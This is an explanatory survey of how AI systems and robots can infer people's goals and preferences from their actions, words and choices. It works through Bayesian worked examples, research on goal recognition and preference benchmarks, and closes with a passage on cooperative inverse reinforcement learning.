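The observer keeps many hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. After every observed step, it extends the plans that have run out and gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted that step. It drops hypotheses with very little weight, though it can bring back a goal it dropped too early. It never has to plan far beyond the person's latest step, which saves a great deal of computation.

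Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their goal-inference method in a maze where single-use keys open the doors to three coloured gems. In one run, the player picked up a key, set off, and then turned back for a second key that only the blue gem required. Their method favoured the yellow gem at first and switched to blue when the player turned back. A method using a Boltzmann model kept giving yellow a high probability, because that model treats undoing a step as another random slip. In a different run, the player wasted a key on the nearest door and could no longer reach the blue gem. Their method still inferred that blue was the goal. Earlier planning-based methods couldn't, because they assumed that people can always reach their goals.

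Eight people also guessed the player's goal in ten such runs. Their guesses correlated at 0.89 with the new method's and at 0.51 with the Boltzmann observer's. This is encouraging, but the group was very small. On a larger set of maze runs, the new method ranked the right gem first 74% of the time when three quarters of the run was visible. An ordinary Boltzmann method stayed at 33%, which is chance, mainly because it couldn't finish its calculations. When the researchers gave it advance information about which situations would come up, it reached 80%. Much of the new method's accuracy advantage therefore came from needing less computation.

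The imperfect runs in that set were easier to interpret because the method's own model of the person had generated them. In a separate test on runs by five real people, the method was right 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in a game of spelling words with blocks. All these tests gave the observer a short list of 3 to 20 possible goals.

### Learning how people actually pursue a goal

Some departures from the best plan are habits, and a system can learn them from examples. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes someone who leaves home either for a grocery to the northeast or for work to the southeast. Two routes to the grocery take equally long, but this person always takes the one through a park to the north. If they set off due east, a system based only on efficient behaviour can't determine which place they are going to, but one trained on their earlier shopping trips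 will infer that they are going to work.

GRAIL learns a separate model of behaviour for each goal from example journeys, then checks which model best predicts a new, unfinished journey. In a simulated version of the park problem, it identified the goal perfectly from the first 20–40% of the path. An older recogniser, trained on optimal behaviour, scored 0.3 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than guessing. When the simulated walkers took the shortest path, the older recogniser did as well as GRAIL or slightly better with two or four possible goals. GRAIL also needs example journeys already labelled with the right goal, and the tests never had more than six goals.

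Language models can use general knowledge to tackle the same problem. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four models the rules of a planning problem, a list of possible goals and some of the actions an agent had taken. They compared the models with a program that counts landmarks, which are actions necessary to reach a given goal. The table shows how often each model and the program included the true goal among their top-ranked answers, averaged over problems from four domains.

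| | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | All seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 45% | 69% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 25% |

GPT-OSS looks best with little evidence, partly because it hedged. When shown 10% of the actions, it named an average of 4.9 goals, out of about 14, as equally likely. GPT-4o did no better with all the actions than with a tenth of them. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that some models stick to what their general knowledge makes plausible, however much evidence they get. In the kitchen, such a model might keep predicting stew because it is winter, whatever the cook picks up. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, did use the additional evidence, but it got only 54% right on the domain with the longest plans, even when it saw every action.

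### Pushes, off switches and clean carpets

Besides carrying out a plan in front of a robot, people reveal what they want when they push its arm aside, switch it off or leave a room in a certain state. The reward-rational choice framework of Jeon and colleagues uses the same method to treat each of these as evidence. The designer specifies the options the person was choosing from and maps each option to an outcome whose value the robot can calculate. The Boltzmann formula then gives the likelihoods.

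Suppose the robot is carrying soup to the table and the cook pushes its arm to one side. She chose that push from all the pushes she could have given at that moment. Each possible push corresponds to a version of the robot's original path, bent smoothly to pass through the point where that push would move the arm. If the path she chose stays further from her laptop than the others, goals that involve protecting the laptop become more probable. The robot learns nothing about where the soup should go, since every bent path still ends at the table.

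She can switch the robot off, which maps to the robot standing still from then on, or do nothing, which maps to it finishing its route. Suppose she either wants only to get her soup quickly, in which case finishing is one unit better than stopping, or wants liquids kept away from the laptop, in which case finishing is two units worse. With $\beta = 1$, she would switch the robot off 27% of the time with the first goal and 88% of the time with the second. If the two goals start out equally likely, switching it off raises the probability of the second to 77%. Leaving it on lowers that probability to 14%, but only if she was watching and could have reached the switch.

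When a robot infers a goal from the state of a room, the options are all the states the room could be in, and each state maps to the histories that could have produced it. In Jeon and colleagues' example, a carpet and a paved path lead to the same place. If the carpet is spotless, people have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should too. The inference depends on how long people have been using the room, since a carpet laid this morning would be spotless anyway.

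The kind of feedback a person chooses can also be evidence of what they want. If a cook switches off a robot arm instead of nudging it or saying something, that suggests a small correction wouldn't have been enough.

### The wrong options and the wrong beta

The inference goes wrong if the robot has incorrect information about what the person could have chosen. Suppose the pot is in the dishwasher and the cook takes the bowl because nothing else is available. She would have taken the bowl for either dish, so the probability of salad should stay at 50%. If the robot counts the pot as available, it raises that probability to 88%.

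*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing the cheaper, fuller bag beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two bags infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

Mistakes of this kind are often harmless. Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across grids with lava, and gave the robot various false assumptions about which routes the person had considered. The typical mistake had no effect on how well the robot then performed. They also proved that mistakes between two sets of options cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either set and the robot is as likely to mistake the first for the second as the reverse. Mistaking one set for the other then helps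 by as much as the opposite mistake hurts.

The robot's inferences were worst when it had considered the best option and the person hadn't, while the person had considered options that the robot had overlooked. At the extreme, the person's choice looks to the robot like the worst one possible for their true goal, so the robot infers the opposite of what they want. A realistic bias can also cause serious errors. In one simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal square, since that is what "goal" normally means. All of those routes crossed lava. The robot assumed the person had also considered a route that stopped short and avoided the lava, so it drew badly wrong conclusions from their choice.

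Overestimating $\beta$ does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the cook is on the phone and choosing carelessly, with a true $\beta$ of 0.5, while the robot assumes 2. After three independent reaches for the bowl, the probability of salad should be 82%, but the robot puts it at 99.8%. If the true $\beta$ is 2 and the robot assumes 0.5, it stays at 82% when it could be nearly certain. It learns too slowly, but doesn't become overconfident. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) reports the same asymmetry from simulations and a study with real people, where overestimating how rational people are can have "dire effects" on what a system learns. Estimating $\beta$ from data for each type of feedback improved the results, even when people's errors were systematic rather than random.

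### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from biases

Data can correct a wrong $\beta$ only if the system already assumes something about how people's choices relate to their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens without such an assumption. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ represents what the person wants, and the planner $p$, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes, turns $R$ into behaviour. The system can observe only the behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$.

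Many pairs produce the same behaviour. If a cook makes a salad every evening, all of these descriptions fit:

- She wants salad and knows how to make it.
- She wants to avoid salad and always does exactly the wrong thing.
- She wants nothing in particular and would move this way whatever her goal was.
- She wants each movement for its own sake, such as reaching for this bowl at this moment.

The bowl-and-pot calculation can represent the first two descriptions. A cook with a negative $\beta$ tends to choose worse options. The values for salad and stew in that example are mirror images, so a cook who wants salad and has $\beta = 2$ behaves exactly like one who wants stew and has $\beta = -2$. If the robot considers both possible, watching more reaches won't change the odds between them.

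More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the system knows what the person would do in every situation. This makes the problem worse than the ordinary kind of ambiguity, such as not knowing whether the cook likes onions because there have never been any in the kitchen. Seeing her in more kitchens would settle that. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood of the behaviour is

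$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

and this has no value until someone supplies $P(p)$, the probabilities of the different planners.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't help either. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program that describes a fitting pair needs only one short extra step to produce the behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The absurd pairs are almost as simple as that limit allows. For instance, a program describing the cook who wants nothing only has to list what she does and add that she always does it. The program for the cook who does exactly the wrong thing is the one for the sensible cook plus two minus signs. A realistic description is probably longer than the absurd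 ones, since it has to specify which biases she has and how strong each one is.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge two weak points in their argument. First, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest. Second, they use arguments about human psychology to support the claim that realistic descriptions are longer, but they don't prove it. The minus-sign argument doesn't depend on that claim, and it is enough to show that simplicity gives no basis for choosing between a goal and its opposite.

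Two descriptions that predict the cook's movements equally well can call for opposite kinds of help, so it matters which one the robot uses when it helps with dinner. In physics, by contrast, two theories that make identical predictions are equally useful. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the same result, compares general relativity with a rival theory that no data could distinguish from it. A physicist can use either, so their probabilities don't matter in practice.

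To get any further, a system needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or which goals are plausible, and no observation can supply these. Even weak assumptions rule out many possibilities. Requiring $\beta$ to be positive excludes the cook who always does the wrong thing, and listing only finished dishes as possible goals excludes the cook who wants each movement for its own sake. Sequential Inverse Plan Search assumes that mistakes come from short and noisy planning. GRAIL relies on labels, so it assumes that whoever labelled the journeys knew where the person was going. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people must share assumptions like these too, because they often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is going wrong.

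These assumptions don't remove the problem of ordinary, systematic mistakes. Suppose the cook burns the onions ten evenings in a row. Burning them is one unit better than not burning them if she likes burnt onions, and one unit worse if she doesn't. A robot that assumes $\beta = 2$ and independent choices will calculate odds of about 485 million to one in favour of her liking burnt onions. If her stove runs too hot, the robot has mistaken a fault in the stove for a preference, and each further dinner with burnt onions will increase the probability it assigns to that preference.

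### When people know that a robot is learning from them

So far the cook has been ignoring the robot. If she knows that it is trying to learn, she may change what she does. Ho and colleagues model a person who is showing a task much like the speaker who picks words with a listener in mind:

$$P_{\text{showing}}(a \mid g) \propto P_{\text{observer}}(g \mid a)^{\alpha}$$

Here $a$ is an action, and a larger $\alpha$ again means that the person more reliably picks the most informative action. Suppose the cook wants to show that she is making a salad and can start with the carrot, the bowl or the pot. With $\beta = 2$, an observer would be 50% sure of salad if she started with the carrot, 88% sure if she started with the bowl and 12% sure if she started with the pot. With $\alpha = 1$, she starts with the bowl 59% of the time, the carrot 33% and the pot 8%. With $\alpha = 3$, she starts with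 the bowl 84% of the time.

The looping in the coloured-tile experiment fits this model. People who were teaching made an average of 1.38 returns to squares they had already crossed, compared with 0.10 for people who were just crossing. A standard learning program that took no account of teaching also recovered the tiles' values better from the teaching demonstrations than from the paths of people who were just crossing.

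Designers could go further and build a robot that expects to be taught. With $\alpha = 3$, such a robot would be 99.8% sure that her goal is salad after she reaches for the bowl once, while an ordinary robot would be 88% sure. In this example, assuming that she is teaching has exactly the same effect as raising $\beta$ from 2 to 6. If she isn't teaching, the robot is as overconfident as if it had badly overestimated her rationality.

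Milli and Dragan illustrate the risk with a robot that has to work out whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts at 50:50 on whether grass is allowed, then sees someone on the pavement. A robot that assumes the person isn't teaching becomes 67% sure that grass is forbidden. A robot that assumes the person is teaching becomes completely sure, since a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person just happened to take the pavement, the second robot is certain of something that may be false.

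That doesn't explain why, in the tile experiment, expecting to be taught gave the robot no advantage even with people who were trying to teach. Part of the reason is that some of them behaved as if they weren't teaching. But when Milli and Dragan simulated a group with the same mixture, the robot that expected teaching was still the more accurate of the two, although its accuracy fell to 90% while the other robot's hardly changed. The real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways, which the study didn't identify, and these reduced accuracy more for the robot that relied more heavily on the model.

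A small example from Milli and Dragan, adapted here to cooking, shows how a model that predicts people's actions better can infer their goals less accurately. Suppose that in nine observed moves, salad makers took lettuce twice and chopped a carrot once, while stew makers chopped a carrot twice and took stock four times. One model has the frequencies for each dish right but assumes that the two dishes are equally common, so it gives even odds of salad and stew when someone chops a carrot. A second model makes the same assumption and also reverses the stew makers' frequencies, so that they chop carrots two thirds of the time. It predicts their moves less well, but when someone chops a carrot it gives two-to-one odds for stew, which matches the data. It does better only because the reversed frequencies compensate for the assumption that the dishes are equally common, when in fact six of the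 nine moves came from stew makers. A designer who corrected only the frequencies would improve the robot's predictions of people's moves but make its inferences about their goals less accurate.

For now, it is probably safest to tell people that the robot is learning from them, but to have it interpret their actions as if they didn't know. Their demonstrations then become clearer, and the robot doesn't rely on them to teach in a particular way.

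## Judging how much each channel tells the system

The booking agent can learn from what the traveller writes and from her past bookings. To measure how much one of these sources helps, a researcher can have the agent predict her next choices from that source alone, then compare its score with its score when it has no information about her. The comparison is necessary because a model trained on a lot of text about people in general will predict many of her choices correctly without either source.

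Results from such tests seem to conflict. In one experiment, an AI agent learned slightly more from real people's choices than from their written instructions. In tests with simulated users, language models usually do better when the user states a preference than when the models have to infer it.

### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, start from a traveller much like this one, who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and may get a very long layover. They studied the problem with lotteries, which are easier to control than flights. In their experiment, 267 adults in the United States each chose between two lotteries 13 times. The participants then spent at least a minute writing a prompt for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, with their earlier choices still in view. Later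 they made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the agents' choices would be checked against these. Their bonus could depend on what an agent chose for them, so they had a reason to write a useful prompt.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5. They predicted the 13 new choices from different information:

| What the agent had | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
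| Two of the person's easy choices | 68% |
| The prompt the person wrote | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

The three-point advantage of choices over prompts is statistically reliable, but it amounts to less than half a question per person. Compared with having no information about the person, the choices added nine points and the prompts added six. Most of each agent's score came from predicting what people generally do.

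Claude probably learned most of what could be learned from the choices. Ellis and Huang also fitted a standard economic model of risk attitudes to the same 13 choices, and it predicted 75% of the new ones. No method could be expected to predict 100%, since people don't choose consistently when two lotteries are about equally attractive.

An agent could match the prompt with two choices instead of all 13, if they came from the harder questions or from a set designed to reveal departures from standard economic theory. Two easy choices weren't enough. In an easy question, one lottery was plainly better or paid far more on average, so most people chose the same way whatever their attitude to risk, and their choices revealed very little about it.

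### What was wrong with the prompts

Text can hold nearly all the useful information in 13 choices. When Claude wrote prompts from the same choices and instructions that each participant had, its prompts did about as well as the choices themselves. They averaged 1,546 characters, against 239 for the participants' prompts. The participants used words such as "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude, and Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as they did.

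So the weak point was what people wrote. Some people may not have noticed the pattern in their own choices, and others may have known it but failed to describe it. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. A writing aid would help the second group more.

Ellis and Huang's second piece of evidence is much weaker. When a person's prompt was closer in meaning to Claude's, the agent using the prompt and the agent using the choices tended to differ less in accuracy, but similarity explained only about 1% of the variation. Models also don't always write good prompts from people's choices. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, the prompts it wrote led to 71% accuracy, no better than people's own. GPT-5.4 reached 74% when given Claude's prompts instead. The main results were otherwise similar, though GPT-5.4 was less likely than Claude to follow the prompt when it conflicted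 with the choices.

### Who does better with which

The agent predicted 46% of people better from their choices, 28% better from their prompts, and the rest equally well from either. Part of this variation must be luck, because with only 13 predictions per person, one question changes the score by nearly eight percentage points, enough to decide which source looks better.

People who break the rules of expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, show a clearer pattern. Someone who chooses $30 for certain over an 80% chance of $40 may well choose a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30. The second choice divides both of the original chances by four, so under the theory the preference shouldn't change. Reversals of this kind are called Allais effects, after the economist Maurice Allais.

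A person could show up to four such effects in the first 13 questions, including some in the opposite direction. Each effect a person showed lowered the agent's accuracy by 4.1 percentage points when it used the prompt, but only by 2.6 when it used the choices. Among people who showed none, the prompt and the choices worked about equally well. A likely reason is that a simple rule describes consistent people well and others badly. The rule "take the safe option" fits the first choice above but not the second, while an agent that sees both choices has seen the reversal.

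When people had to give an agent either their prompt or their choices, 56% picked the more accurate source, excluding ties, which is statistically no better than chance. Luck makes this result look worse than it is, because nobody can foresee which source will win by a single question. But people who gave their prompt also misjudged it, expecting on average that it would do better than their choices when it did worse. Most people (82%) picked the source they expected to do at least as well as the other, so more accurate expectations would probably have led to better decisions.

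### When a plain statement works better

Most tests of language models suggest the opposite. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, a benchmark built from 1,000 preferences, each paired with a question whose usual answer would be wrong for that user. For example, a user who doesn't like jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. In one version, the user states the preference in a sentence. In another, the assistant offers several options and the user accepts or rejects some of them. In a third, the preference comes up during a longer conversation about something else. Unrelated conversation then follows before the user asks the question.

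The table shows how often the answer followed the preference after ten turns of conversation, when the question came with a reminder to consider earlier preferences.

| Model | User stated the preference | User revealed it by choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.0% | 90.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 93.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.7% | 80.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 89.6% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 84.5% | 67.3% |
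| Llama 3 70B | 45.7% | 49.6% |

These models are several generations old, so their absolute scores are mainly of historical interest. The reminder mattered far more than how the preference was expressed. Without it, Claude 3 Sonnet respected only 13.4% of the stated preferences and 7.3% of the others. Most of its failures with both kinds therefore came from not using information it already had.

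The size of the gap also depended on the topic. With the reminder, Claude 3 Sonnet respected every hotel preference, whether stated or inferred. For diets, it respected 98% of the stated preferences and 63% of those it had to infer. People can turn down a dish for many reasons, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a choice doesn't always identify the preference behind it.

Much newer models still do worse when they have to work from a record of what someone did. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models three demonstrations by a simulated person in a house, followed by a vague instruction such as "prepare an apple" in a different room. The demonstrations showed a preference that the instruction left out. Some preferences were rules about handling and storing things, such as keeping perishables in the fridge, and others were about the order of tasks, such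 as cleaning a surface before putting anything on it.

Xu and colleagues counted the steps they would have to add, delete or replace to turn each plan into the correct one. The correct plans averaged about 16 steps for the handling rules and 36 for the ordering rules.

| Wrong steps per plan | Model gets the preference in words | Model infers it and writes it down first | Model plans straight from the demonstrations |
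|---|---|---|---|
| Handling: GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 2.41 | 6.07 |
| Handling: Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.16 | 2.56 | 6.72 |
| Handling: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.16 | 4.28 | 8.72 |
| Ordering: GPT-5.5 | 9.77 | 12.48 | 21.92 |
| Ordering: Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.17 | 13.84 | 21.47 |
| Ordering: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.24 | 12.57 | 24.51 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude had an accurate text log of the demonstrations, while Gemini had to watch video. When the preference was stated in words, all three made almost no mistakes on the handling rules, so their difficulty was in working out the preference. The ordering rules were also hard to carry out, since the models got about ten steps wrong even when they knew the rule.

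Writing down the inferred preference before planning cut errors by between a third and two thirds, so a system can benefit from putting a preference into words even when the person never did. In the lottery experiment, doing this worked no better than using the raw choices, perhaps because 13 short choices are easier to use than a long log full of irrelevant movements.

Xu and colleagues also checked how often the models could identify the preference. GPT-5.5 identified 92.5% of the handling rules with demonstrations. It identified 82.0% without them, because the rules often match common habits, such as keeping perishables in the fridge. The high score is therefore weak evidence that it learned from the person. For the ordering rules, demonstrations raised its score from 18.7% to 78.0%, so most of its success there came from the person's behaviour.

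### Hints, and people who don't fit the pattern

Between a plain statement and silent behaviour there are many ways of letting a preference show. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, compared four of them, using 100 invented users and long conversation histories:

- The user states the preference directly.
- The user mentions it explicitly while discussing something else.
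- The user hints at it, through a rhetorical question, a metaphor or a contrast.
- The user reports good and bad experiences over several conversations, from which the preference follows.

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini followed the preference less well at each step down the list, except that the last two did not differ significantly. Llama 3.3 70B and one of the Qwen models showed no significant decline. Guo and colleagues suggest that models like these barely looked for preferences, so the form made little difference.

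The hints were clear enough to understand. People who saw only the relevant conversation picked the right one of four answers 98% of the time for hints and 96% for reported experiences. These scores somewhat overstate how clear the hints were, because a model that saw no conversation still got 56% right by picking the answer that looked different from the others. Even so, much of the models' difficulty seems to come from having to find the hint in a long history and recognise when to use it.

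A small additional test supports this. It rated a Qwen model from 1 to 5 on how well it showed awareness of the user's preference. When the model looked up the five most relevant exchanges, it scored 4.45 after direct statements and 3.70 after reported experiences. With a memory program that kept track of the user across conversations, it scored 4.48 after direct statements and 4.29 after reported experiences.

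Hints are particularly easy to miss when they point to something unexpected. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with 1,000 invented users who reveal preferences while asking for help with something else. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to polish an email that mentions where they like to eat. Across several OpenAI models, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 48.9% for preferences that fit the stereotype of someone with the user's background, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for those that went against the stereotype. Guessing would give 25%.

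Bayes' rule shows how a reasonable system can make this mistake. Suppose a model thinks, from a user's background, that there is an 80% chance they have the typical preference. A remark in an email is three times as likely if they have the unusual one. The probability of the unusual preference rises from 20% to

$$\frac{3 \times 0.2}{3 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.8} = 0.43$$

and the model still bets on the typical one. If the user says outright what they prefer, and that sentence is fifty times as likely from someone who means it, the probability rises to 93%. A plain statement therefore helps most where the starting assumption is wrong. PersonaMem-v2 can't confirm this directly, because it has no version in which users state their preferences.

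The models also had trouble telling whose preference was whose. They were right 42.1% of the time about users' own preferences, but only 17.5% of the time when they had to separate someone else's from the user's. A booking agent would make the same mistake if it inferred a traveller's taste in hotels from a trip she booked for her parents.

### Why the results seem to conflict

The designers of these benchmarks first choose a preference, then write a sentence stating it and make up behaviour or hints to match. They grade the system's answer against the original preference. The statement therefore can't be wrong or leave out anything important, while the behaviour may fit several preferences equally well.

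The lottery experiment used each person's later choices as the answer key, since there was no written record of their correct preference. Their earlier choices were the same kind of data. To write the prompt, however, people had to work out how to describe their preferences, and many did it badly. In each case, the better source is the one closest in form to the answer key.

A model can use a good statement very well, but people often don't provide one. When Claude wrote the statement in the lottery experiment, the text was as useful as the choices but no more useful, probably because 13 similar decisions are much better evidence than a rejected dish or an email about dinner.

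That also explains why systems seem to need an unusual person's choices in one study and their statements in the others. The lottery players' choices showed their unusual pattern directly, but their prompts often didn't. In PersonaMem-v2 the behaviour is a passing remark, which may be too weak as evidence to change what the model already assumes.

A fair comparison would have the same real people provide both sources, in their own words and from their own lives. Ellis and Huang come closest, but their participants knew their choices would guide an AI agent. That made the choices partly a demonstration, unlike a flight someone booked two years ago. The participants also wrote their prompts while looking at 13 relevant choices of their own, which a traveller typing a request doesn't normally do. A better test would include old records that nobody produced for the system, and have some people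 write their prompts before making their choices.

The test would also need to present both sources to the system under the same conditions. If one is at the top of the page and the other is somewhere in 100,000 words of chat, the test mostly measures how well the system searches. The researchers should record how much of the person's time each source takes. They should also include some new decisions that differ from the old ones, since past choices have an advantage when the next problem is nearly the same. Having people repeat a few decisions would show how consistent they are, which limits how high any system could score.

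The hardest part is choosing what to score the predictions against. Scoring them against later choices counts every mistake as a preference, so a system that correctly predicted someone would burn the onions at the next ten dinners would get full marks. Scoring them against what people say they want brings back the problem that people may word it badly. A researcher could instead carry out both agents' decisions, without saying which is which, and ask people afterwards which outcome they prefer. That isn't perfect either, but it doesn't favour one source from the start.

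### Showing and telling between people

People who teach each other also have to choose between words and examples. In Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), *Show or Tell?*, a learner had eight seconds per round to steer a robot around a screen and collect objects whose value depended on colour and shape in a way the learner didn't know. A teacher who could see the values either sent messages after each round or replayed the round while the learner watched. Only some teachers could also see the colours and shapes on the learner's screen.

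When teacher and learner saw the same things, telling and showing worked about equally well, with average final scores of 100 and 98. When the teacher couldn't see colours and shapes, learners who watched demonstrations still scored 105, but those who received messages scored 59, the same as the average for people who had no teacher. Their teachers had fallen back on advice such as "top left corner is the best", which was useless once the objects changed. Similarly, a traveller's instruction to take "the second one down" won't help an agent whose list is in a different order from the one on her screen.

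Words were more precise when they worked. For example, pink circles could be worth the most, other circles less, and triangles nothing. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to go for circles in general. A teacher who picks up a pink circle may be choosing it for its colour, its shape, or both. Only learners who got messages from a teacher with the same view gave the pink circles their proper weight. But those teachers often mentioned the best objects at once and were slow to say that triangles were worthless, if they ever did. Sumers and colleagues suggest demonstrating the general behaviour first, then correcting the details in words.

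Words also have an advantage when there is more to learn. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) varied the complexity of the concept in an experiment with 416 people, and language worked better than demonstrations for the harder ones. That may only be because people already share a rich language. To test this, in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) trained pairs of neural networks that had to invent their own code. One network was given the value of each colour and shape. It could send the other either ten symbols or two worked examples, and the other then had to pick the best of three objects.

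With three colours and three shapes, examples worked better than symbols in situations the networks hadn't trained on. With four or more of each, symbols worked better, and examples got worse as the game grew. This is probably because two examples cover a smaller share of a larger game. Going from three to six of each raises the number of possible examples from 84 to 7,140, but the number of facts to pass on, such as "red is good", only from six to twelve. The result might change if the teacher could send more examples in the harder games, so it favours words mainly when examples are scarce.

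### Choosing a channel

A system should start with words when a preference could be written as a rule, especially one with several conditions. "No layover over three hours, unless it saves me at least $200" takes a few seconds to type, but an agent might need dozens of bookings to infer it. Words are also the better starting point for anything the person has never done. Past choices are better for trade-offs that people make case by case, such as price against comfort or risk against reward, provided the next decision resembles the earlier ones. A few examples are a safer start than a description if the person and the system see different things.

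How informative each source is also depends on the person. Asking people which source describes them better isn't enough, but with enough history the system can test this by holding back some past decisions and comparing how well it predicts them from the person's written instructions and from their remaining decisions. A dozen held-back decisions is too few, because one lucky guess could decide the comparison. If someone has unusual tastes, the system needs either a plain statement of those tastes or several choices that show them directly. With only hints, it will tend to treat them as a typical person.

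A written request is often the easiest source to get, because the person has to say something anyway, and it is available from the first day. Old records take no effort from the person, but the system has to find the relevant ones and know the circumstances behind them. If there are none, two well-chosen comparisons may be as informative as a paragraph of instructions. For example, the system could ask the traveller to choose between a $180 ticket with a seven-hour stop and a $240 nonstop. Swapping the prices would make the question useless, because the nonstop would then be both cheaper and faster.

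## Combining words and actions in one estimate

The kitchen robot put salad at 88% after the cook reached for the large bowl. Now she says "pass the pot". Suppose that a cook at this point would say so 5% of the time if she were making a salad (she might want to boil some eggs) and 60% of the time if she were making a stew. The robot applies Bayes' rule again, starting from the 88%:

$$P(\text{salad} \mid \text{bowl, “pass the pot”}) = \frac{0.88 \times 0.05}{0.88 \times 0.05 + 0.12 \times 0.6} = 0.38$$

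Salad becomes less likely than stew because her words are 12 times as probable with stew, while the reach was only 7.4 times as probable with salad. The order of the evidence makes no difference. If she had spoken first, her words alone would have put salad at 8%, and the reach would have raised it to 38%. The robot needs no separate rule for choosing between words and actions, since the likelihoods determine how much each one counts.

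### What people leave unsaid

The calculation multiplies the likelihood of the action by the likelihood of the words:

$$P(a, u \mid g) = P(a \mid g)\,P(u \mid g)$$

The independence assumption is that, among people with the same goal, what someone has just done has no effect on what they say.

What a person has been doing often affects how their words should be interpreted. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a woman who puts several books into a box and then asks a robot, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" She can say "that" without naming the object because the robot has been watching her.

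Multiplying can turn an omission like this into false evidence. Suppose the cook reaches for the bowl and then asks for "the tomatoes", when the kitchen has both fresh and tinned ones. Either kind will do for a stew, so people making one say "the tomatoes" 80% of the time. A salad needs fresh ones, so a salad maker who hasn't touched anything says "the tomatoes" only 20% of the time and "the fresh tomatoes" otherwise. With those figures, the robot lowers its probability of salad from 88% to 65%. But a salad maker who has just taken the bowl may think it's obvious which tomatoes she means. If she also says "the tomatoes" 80% of the time, her words carry no information about the dish, and the estimate should stay at 88%.

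Multiplying can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the robot starts at 50:50 and the cook says "I'll get the pot", which is again 12 times as likely if she is making stew. The robot now puts stew at 92%. When she then takes the pot, it multiplies by 12 again and gets 99%. But if people nearly always do what they have just announced, taking the pot adds almost no new evidence, and the estimate should stay at about 92%.

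In both cases the robot should use the likelihood of each new piece of evidence given both the goal and what has already happened. That likelihood is harder to estimate because it depends on combinations of words and actions, and there are far more combinations than individual words and actions.

### A game with one shared score

A cook who says "pass the pot" expects the robot to do part of the work, so a model of someone cooking alone doesn't quite fit her. An assistance game is a model of a person and a machine working together when only the person knows the goal. The best-known version is from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016).

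The game starts with a situation and a goal $g$. The person knows the goal, and the robot knows only how probable each possible goal is. At every step both of them act and see what the other did. One reward function, which depends on the person's goal, scores them both, and together they try to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; g)\Big]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the person's and the robot's actions, and $\gamma$ (at most 1) makes later rewards count for less. The robot doesn't take over the person's desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot which simply copied the goals it observed would want coffee in the morning.

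The shared score gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so neither needs to be instructed to do so. In one example, a person makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. She values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that takes this as her best effort learns that she prefers paperclips, but not by how much, so it makes 90 paperclips, for a total value of 47.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but a robot that expects her to teach can infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, for a total of 51.

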